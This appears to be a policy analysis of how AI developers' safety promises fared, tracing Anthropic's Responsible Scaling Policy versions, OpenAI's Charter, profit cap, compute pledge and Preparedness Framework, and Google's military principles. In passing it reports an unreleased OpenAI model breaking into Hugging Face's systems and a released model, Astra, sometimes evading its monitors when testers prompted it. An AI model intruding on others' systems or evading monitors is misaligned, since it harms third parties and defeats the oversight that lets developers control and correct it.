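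Vague promises are also easier to keep. The signatories promised the White House that they would work on "protecting children", without saying from what or how. Meta got this point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against the promise. A stricter reading would have lowered many scores, but a company could reasonably have objected that it had never promised anything so specific.

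The scores may also reflect the graders' opinions about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios noted that several of its experts share those concerns. Someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated might give the same companies much better grades for existential safety, where none got more than a D+. But anyone can see that Mistral has not published a framework, whatever they think of the risks. The index is more reliable as a record of such facts than as a measure of each company's safety.

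A company can also improve its record by promising less. An auditor who checks its conduct only against the current text will miss this change, so the auditor has to compare the new text with the old one, as the institute's experts did.

The percentages also give easy and hard promises equal weight. Wang and colleagues gave one point for reporting a model's capabilities, which every company did, and one point for a programme to catch insider threats, which only Anthropic described. The White House commitments did not require companies to delay a model or keep it off the market, so none of the 30 items did either, and a company could have met them all without giving up a sale to a rival.

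## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for a British audience, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, after 29 months, and there is no sign that the promise ever led it to pause.

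### The promise of 2023

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 would apply to any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training a model that needed ASL-3.

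Under the pause procedure, Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model was still about sixfold in effective compute below the danger threshold, so that the model couldn't cross the threshold between tests. If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could restart only after finishing the safeguards or finding that the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock it down and consider deleting it.

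Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". A company that needs revenue from its next model to cover its current costs can't afford to keep a promise to pause.

The policy let Anthropic loosen its limits in response to reckless rivals only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state so careless that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first. A footnote added that when Anthropic judged how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because the danger of their models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

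But Anthropic's board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy.

### How the conditions loosened

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept a promise to pause. Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training" if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. But the exception for rivals became much broader. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

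The new clause no longer required the rival to be a rogue state or the catastrophe to be imminent. It gave Anthropic the excuse that the 2023 footnote had ruled out. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote too, and the change log, which described the most notable changes, did not list it. Anthropic also dropped the promise about finances. The new text said only that the company would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

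Other changes were reasonable responses to experience. In its version history, Anthropic admitted several lapses in the first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions just before the policy met its first threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined these as people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

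Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a would-be terrorist was more likely to trick the public version into helping. That is plausible, although an employee who sold the weights would be giving the buyer a model without the public version's safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, and an outsider can't easily tell how much it met the standard by improving its safeguards and how much by lowering the standard.

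### The threshold it did meet

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that its models were too weak to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it wasn't sure that they were strong enough either. Version 2.0 required the company to treat a model as over the threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the policy, has described how much of the company had to help. Engineers had to build the classifiers into its products and keep them cheap to run. Partners that sold access to Claude had to run them too. Customers complained about false alarms, and staff had to decide who should get an exemption. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become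 so good at blocking this kind of misuse without something like the RSP.

He works for the company, so this isn't independent evidence, but it is specific and credible. A business would not normally annoy biologists who are paying customers to reduce a risk it can't prove exists. This is probably the best example so far of an if-then commitment working as intended.

This was still a fairly gentle test of the promise. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and it did not mention any model that the safeguards had delayed.

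### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely on 24 February 2026. The new text has two lists of safeguards for each level of danger. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The operative words changed as follows:

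| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What it might do if rivals were careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" if safeguards lag | Loosen its limits, but only in "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "will pause training" until ASL-3 security is ready | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards | Keep its existing safeguards without adding the stronger ones |
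| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

The biggest practical difference is in security. Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale of protection for model weights should stop most theft by states. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected to need something like this for its most dangerous future models. In version 3.0, level 4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry. For AI that could do the work of large research teams, Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, record and analyse all its important development work, and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still leave its models open to theft by a determined state.

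Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force. It also added some new promises:

- Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which estimates the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead.
- It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not "hard commitments".
- If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

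If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. In 2023 the company refused to use that argument at all.

### Who has to move first?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy was already conditional in principle because of its escape clause. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't follow, but now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do.

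Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and that Anthropic's present safeguards score 5 but its next generation of models requires 8.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All those near the threshold have reached 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One is close behind with only 5 | May drop below 8 | 5 |
| It can't tell how careful they are | 8 | 5 |
| All are far behind | 8 | 8, until the lead is gone |

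The old and new policies differ most when Anthropic can't tell whether its rivals are being careful. This is likely to be the usual case, since Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know. The old policy required Anthropic to show that a rival was reckless before it could relax, whereas the new one requires strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful before Anthropic has to do more.

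If two companies both adopt the old policy, both start at 8, and neither gives the other a reason to relax. Under the new policy, each can stay at 5 while it waits for proof that the other has reached 8. The outcome then depends on what each company expects of the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. By starting at 5, Anthropic makes the worse outcome, in which both stay there, more likely.

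The promise to delay while in the lead also requires less than it seems to. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see its lead already takes as much care as the lead allows, even without a promise. Anthropic's promise might still help if its managers were tempted to use a lead for profit rather than safety, but it stops working when the race is close, which is when a promise would matter most.

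### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

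Gan's model suggests a different result, since the world in it becomes safer even when only one developer slows down. But all developers in that model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that the company is more careful than whoever would overtake it.

The announcement also gave three reasons why the old policy had not worked as the company hoped.

One problem was that the thresholds turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments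 to act, but uncertain evidence of risk isn't persuasive.

Another was that governments had moved slowly, and that in Washington the emphasis had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

The third reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise level 5, but a weaker reason to stop promising level 4, which RAND did not describe that way in the passage Anthropic quoted.

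Vagueness was also a limited obstacle, because the old policy already specified what Anthropic should do when it was unsure. But following the policy was becoming more demanding. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

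### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give regulators something to copy and create agreement about the risks, none of which required an unbreakable promise.

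Karnofsky thought a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that staff would learn little from one they couldn't hit. He thought blocking help with biological weapons was such a target, but protecting models from the best state hackers was not. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

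He also thought the promise gave people a reason to fool themselves. If admitting that a model is dangerous would stop the company's work, everyone involved has a motive to find that it isn't. People can be more honest in a Risk Report that leads to no automatic penalty. This is probably his best argument, but it could also support letting an outsider decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Removing the penalty also makes it easier for Anthropic to release a dangerous model.

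Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics it would make Anthropic look alarmist, while its rivals raised more money and hired more people. He adds that whoever is winning a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone could specify them in advance.

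That directly challenges the case for early promises, because a company that binds itself early may bind itself to the wrong thing, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. It is less clear that the dilemma explains this case, because Anthropic learned at least as much about how keeping its promise would hurt the company as about how the promise was mistaken.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did, based mostly on how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. When a critic complained that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the sentence in bold on the second page. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses.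 Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state hackers.

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. The policy's text partly supports him, because it always allowed amendments. But Anthropic had called its ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", and few readers would have guessed that the pause itself could be amended. Karnofsky concedes that the policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral promise, and that Anthropic is partly responsible.

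The impression helped people who worried about AI to feel comfortable working for Anthropic, or to stop criticising those who did. O'Keefe and colleagues expected an early promise to bring benefits like these. If a company can enjoy them for two years and then drop the promise before it becomes hard to keep, it gains a good deal while giving up very little.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought a company should answer for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the rule on the day of a release. But he concluded that from now on the company offers "no commitments, only statements of intent", and he expects the retreat to make other developers less willing to make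 sacrifices for safety. He put more faith in the stands a company takes now, such as Anthropic's against the Pentagon, than in those it promises to take later.

Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They saw three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they thought was the best of the three. Their first reaction had been "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

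Williams and Freund's comparison undervalues one advantage of the escape clause. To use it, Anthropic would have had to say publicly that AI had become dangerous, that its own models were part of the danger, and that it was lowering its standards because of a rival. That would have been front-page news. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may have to make much the same admissions in a Risk Report, but Williams and Freund acknowledge that a report in which the company finds the risk unacceptable and justifies a release anyway is unlikely to cause the same reaction.

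They also worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the reports. The AI Safety Index did find weakened pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta by July 2026. But those companies had competitive reasons of their own, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

### Who checks the new promises?

Under the new policy, Anthropic chooses its goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Williams and Freund compare this to marking its own homework. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic replied that no established organisations do this kind of review and that it was already running trials. METR has since reviewed part of one report.

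Four small updates followed between April and July 2026, and they didn't all change the policy in the same direction. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, though it was always free to do so. Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose, in general terms, whenever it leaves something out of a published report.

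Under the same version, at least 200 employees must see the full text, down from everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But version 3.0 had relied on a large number of staff to object if the public report concealed something important, and fewer can now do so.

Anthropic also kept revising the definition of "highly capable", which matters because its promises to delay for the sake of safety apply only to models at that level. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If progress normally multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would mean multiplying it by 81. Anthropic specified that it would not count cases where AI greatly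 sped up research while other factors slowed it down by as much. The company may be right that such a trend is less alarming, but with a definition this demanding, AI could become much more capable without the promises applying.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching its planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These are easy things to promise, though, and only harder goals will show whether the Roadmap can influence the company as the old policy did.

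### What the promise cost, and what it achieved

The 2023 promise fails the first of the three questions because Anthropic has removed its central sentence. Anthropic did better on conduct. It seems to have followed each version of its policy while it was in force, apart from the lapses it reported itself, and in 2025 it treated a doubtful case as a dangerous one. But it twice removed a requirement shortly before it would have had to comply.

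The ASL-3 safeguards took money and staff time, and frustrated some customers. Version 2.0 estimated that the security alone would need 5–10% of employees. The promise to pause never required any sacrifice, because Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the thresholds with expensive requirements. In the models of promises, a company can escape a commitment this way, by announcing new terms before it breaks the old ones.

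The policy still achieved more than many promises that companies have left unchanged. Besides the classifiers, it gave other developers a model to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies later added classifiers for biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require such frameworks. They might have done so without Anthropic, but a practice is easier to require when several companies already follow it.

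The duty to have a safety framework spread more easily than the duty to pause. California's law makes large developers follow the framework they publish, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they put in it. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

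## What happened to OpenAI's founding and early safety promises?

OpenAI's early promises were broader than Anthropic's promise to pause. They covered who would control the company, how much its investors could earn, and what it would do if a careful rival got ahead. OpenAI made several of them before it had a product to sell.

| Promise | Made in | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nonprofit stays in control | 2015–19 | Survives, after two attorneys general stepped in |
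| Investors' returns are capped | 2019 | Openly dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI helps a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | 2018 | Never triggered, and missing from the 2026 principles |
| Alignment research gets 20% of computing power | 2023 | Reportedly not delivered, then redefined |
| OpenAI holds back models that are too risky | 2023 | Openly revised in 2025 |

### Helping a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, but also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. The two statements are consistent only if OpenAI expects to give up its lead at the very end of the race.

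In February 2023, OpenAI still cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as an example of how it had tried to set up its structure so that its incentives favoured a good outcome.

The clause didn't specify who would decide whether a rival qualified. A better-than-even chance of success within two years was only a "typical" trigger, and the rival also had to be closer to AGI than OpenAI was. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance, Anthropic would pass the two-year test, but OpenAI could say it expected to get there first. Anthropic might reasonably estimate the opposite. The clause is therefore least likely to apply when the race is close.

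Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay which argues that the commitment already applies, and that OpenAI should give up the race because Anthropic's methods and culture make it the kind of project the Charter describes. Anthropic has a good claim to be safety-conscious, although dropping its own promise to pause has weakened that claim. It is much harder to show that Anthropic is clearly ahead in the race.

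OpenAI probably came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Just after dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, its board approached Anthropic about a merger, The Information reported at the time. The merger did not happen, and Altman returned within days. There is no sign that the board was invoking the Charter.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) replaced the clause with a much weaker statement. He expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI goes further. That could include a pause, but he names no condition that would trigger one and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. He also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not mention the old clause or explain its absence. *OpenAI redefines its mission*, published by heise, described a broader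 shift of emphasis from the Charter towards economic and social questions.

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but it seems to be letting it lapse.

### The nonprofit and the cap on profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors. Early investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophic.

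In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would remain in control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October, on conditions that included these:

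- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

This is more than the Charter provided, because somebody outside the company can now object if OpenAI ignores it. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves.

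OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, and its nonprofit initially received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rose enough. Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. The nonprofit gave up the most if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the cap was designed for. For example, if investors could have taken $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps (the real figure isn't public), and the company is eventually worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $312 billion under the new arrangement and $200 billion under the old one, ignoring the extra shares and any later dilution. If the company is worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

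Altman argued in May 2025 that the profit cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. Circumstances had changed, but if competition was going to keep profits below the cap, it would have cost investors nothing and they would have had little reason to want it removed. Investors clearly did want a more conventional company. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

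Critics have also emphasized changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI deleted most of the statement in 2024, leaving only a sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlights the loss of the word "safely". That loss matters less than it seems, because OpenAI had already used almost the same short sentence in its 2018 Charter. The removal of the claim that OpenAI did not need to generate a financial return is more revealing, since by then it plainly did.

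### Could a founder enforce the promise?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars in its early years. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the nonprofit purpose he had given the money for. He sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

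The verdict shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a promise like OpenAI's founding one, even if he was there when OpenAI made it and can afford the best lawyers. It does not mean that OpenAI kept the promise. A plaintiff can lose a case like this because he sued too late, or because an understanding between founders was never a contract.

Musk was also poorly placed to defend the promise because he owned a competitor, xAI. xAI was suing OpenAI separately over trade secrets, and a federal judge dismissed that case in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Rivals have the money and the motive to hold a developer to its word, but they would also benefit from slowing it down, so it is hard to tell whether they want to enforce a promise or hinder a competitor.

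The attorneys general achieved much more without a trial. They had a clear legal duty to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI needed their cooperation to complete its restructuring.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

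OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That was much less than a fifth of everything OpenAI had, which is how many people remember the promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date, it owed the team 20 units over four years, or about five a year. The team's share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company grew. If the company used 1,000 units in those four years, the team's share would be 2%.

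Even so, in May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune cited several people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down requests for chips, and that the team's allocation never came close to the promised 20%. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

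That July, Altman restated the promise in different terms, saying OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Such efforts can include filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway, while superalignment was long-term research with no obvious commercial use. The new wording may still sound more generous, because it no longer refers to a fixed stock of computing power from 2023.

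OpenAI could also point out that the four years don't end until July 2027, but that defence is weak because the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists. On the available evidence OpenAI broke this promise, although nobody outside the company can be sure, because it never published how much computing power it had secured or how that power was used.

OpenAI has since shown that it can spend heavily on safety when the need is immediate. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a new system for monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring protects OpenAI's own research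 as well as the public.

### The Preparedness Framework and careless rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI promised not to release any model rated above medium. It replaced this rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

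OpenAI's change to its model ratings was less of a retreat than it sounds. The old ratings applied to a model after OpenAI had added safeguards, so a very capable model could still count as medium risk if its safeguards were good enough. The new ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* now requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it requires them during development too.

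Other changes did narrow the promise. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules. It also removed the low and medium levels, saying it had not used them in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that these levels helped outsiders see how quickly a model was approaching the dangerous ones.

The new clause about rivals attracted the most attention. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

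- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, which Anthropic's October 2024 clause did not. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons score 8 out of 10, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3, and another developer with the same clause could do likewise, but neither could go below 3. The minimum therefore depends on how weak the most careless company's safeguards are.

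The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. If anyone can already get reliable help with a weapon from the rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk.

OpenAI has not publicly announced any use of the clause, but rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The group could conclude that weaker safeguards are enough because the danger already exists elsewhere, without treating this as a formal adjustment. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

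In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to such a model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its model Astra might be at that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

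In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training safeguards as still in progress. The update therefore apparently came too late, although OpenAI had stated only an expectation, not a commitment.

OpenAI did better on the substance. It paused some training and strengthened its safeguards instead of looking for a careless rival to justify weaker ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists safeguards including tighter isolation, more resistance to misuse, and monitoring whenever outside customers let Astra use tools. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It passed at least part of this test of its commitments, but we can't say whether it passed all of it, because OpenAI alone judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra while acknowledging that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when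 testers told it to try.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Less time for testing

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the new clause to growing pressure to release models quickly. By then, two newspapers had reported that this pressure was also affecting safety tests. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

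In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's models now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

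Both accounts can be true. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, and testers who have examined one model know where to look in the next. But automation doesn't help as much with abilities nobody thought to test for, and some studies can't be rushed. OpenAI's framework lists laboratory studies of biological risk among the "deep dives" it may order when automated tests are not enough. The testers spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how typical their experience was.

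None of this broke an explicit promise. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models, but it hadn't said for how long, and its framework sets no minimum testing period.

### Was it all commercial pressure?

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, the investors and chip suppliers who pay for enormous training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. SoftBank's terms fit this prediction closely, and the rival clause fits it too, since OpenAI wrote competition into the text.

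Commercial pressure only partly explains why the 20% promise failed. Chips were scarce, and any that the superalignment team used could not serve customers or train the next product. But the team's most powerful supporter, Sutskever, had also voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and probably had little influence over budgets after Altman returned. A promise that depends on one executive's standing can fail even at a company that isn't short of money.

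Altman says OpenAI changed because it learned from experience. In 2019 it was nervous about releasing its GPT-2 model. He now calls that a "misplaced worry" and says it taught the company to release systems gradually and learn from their use. He is right about GPT-2, and it is reasonable for a company to change its mind about a new technology. But most of the changes up to 2025 gave OpenAI more freedom, so it may have been drawn to some of its new beliefs because they were convenient. The delays of August 2026 are better evidence that it changes course for reasons other than profit, although its model had just broken into another firm's systems, which also gave it legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

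The law has probably shaped the wording of newer promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California and European Union rules. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has divided its documents similarly. We don't know what either company's lawyers advised, but a lawyer would have good reason to keep a promise out of a document that a regulator can enforce.

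## Do promises about military use survive pressure from governments?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each ruled out some military uses of their AI. Google and OpenAI dropped their bans without any public ultimatum from a government. Anthropic's limits were much narrower, and it kept them in 2026 even when the Pentagon threatened to cut it off from a large part of its business.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

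In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and worked on drone footage for it. Google's employees petitioned the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google told them that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI Principles.

Google promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

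This wording was open to interpretation. Software that finds trucks in a video doesn't injure anyone, and Google had described its part in Maven as non-offensive. Google and a critic could disagree about whether the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time or to help choose targets. Google might have been able to take on similar work again without changing its principles.

The promise may have cost Google the chance to win a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew from the competition in October 2018, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, which might have been reason enough to withdraw.

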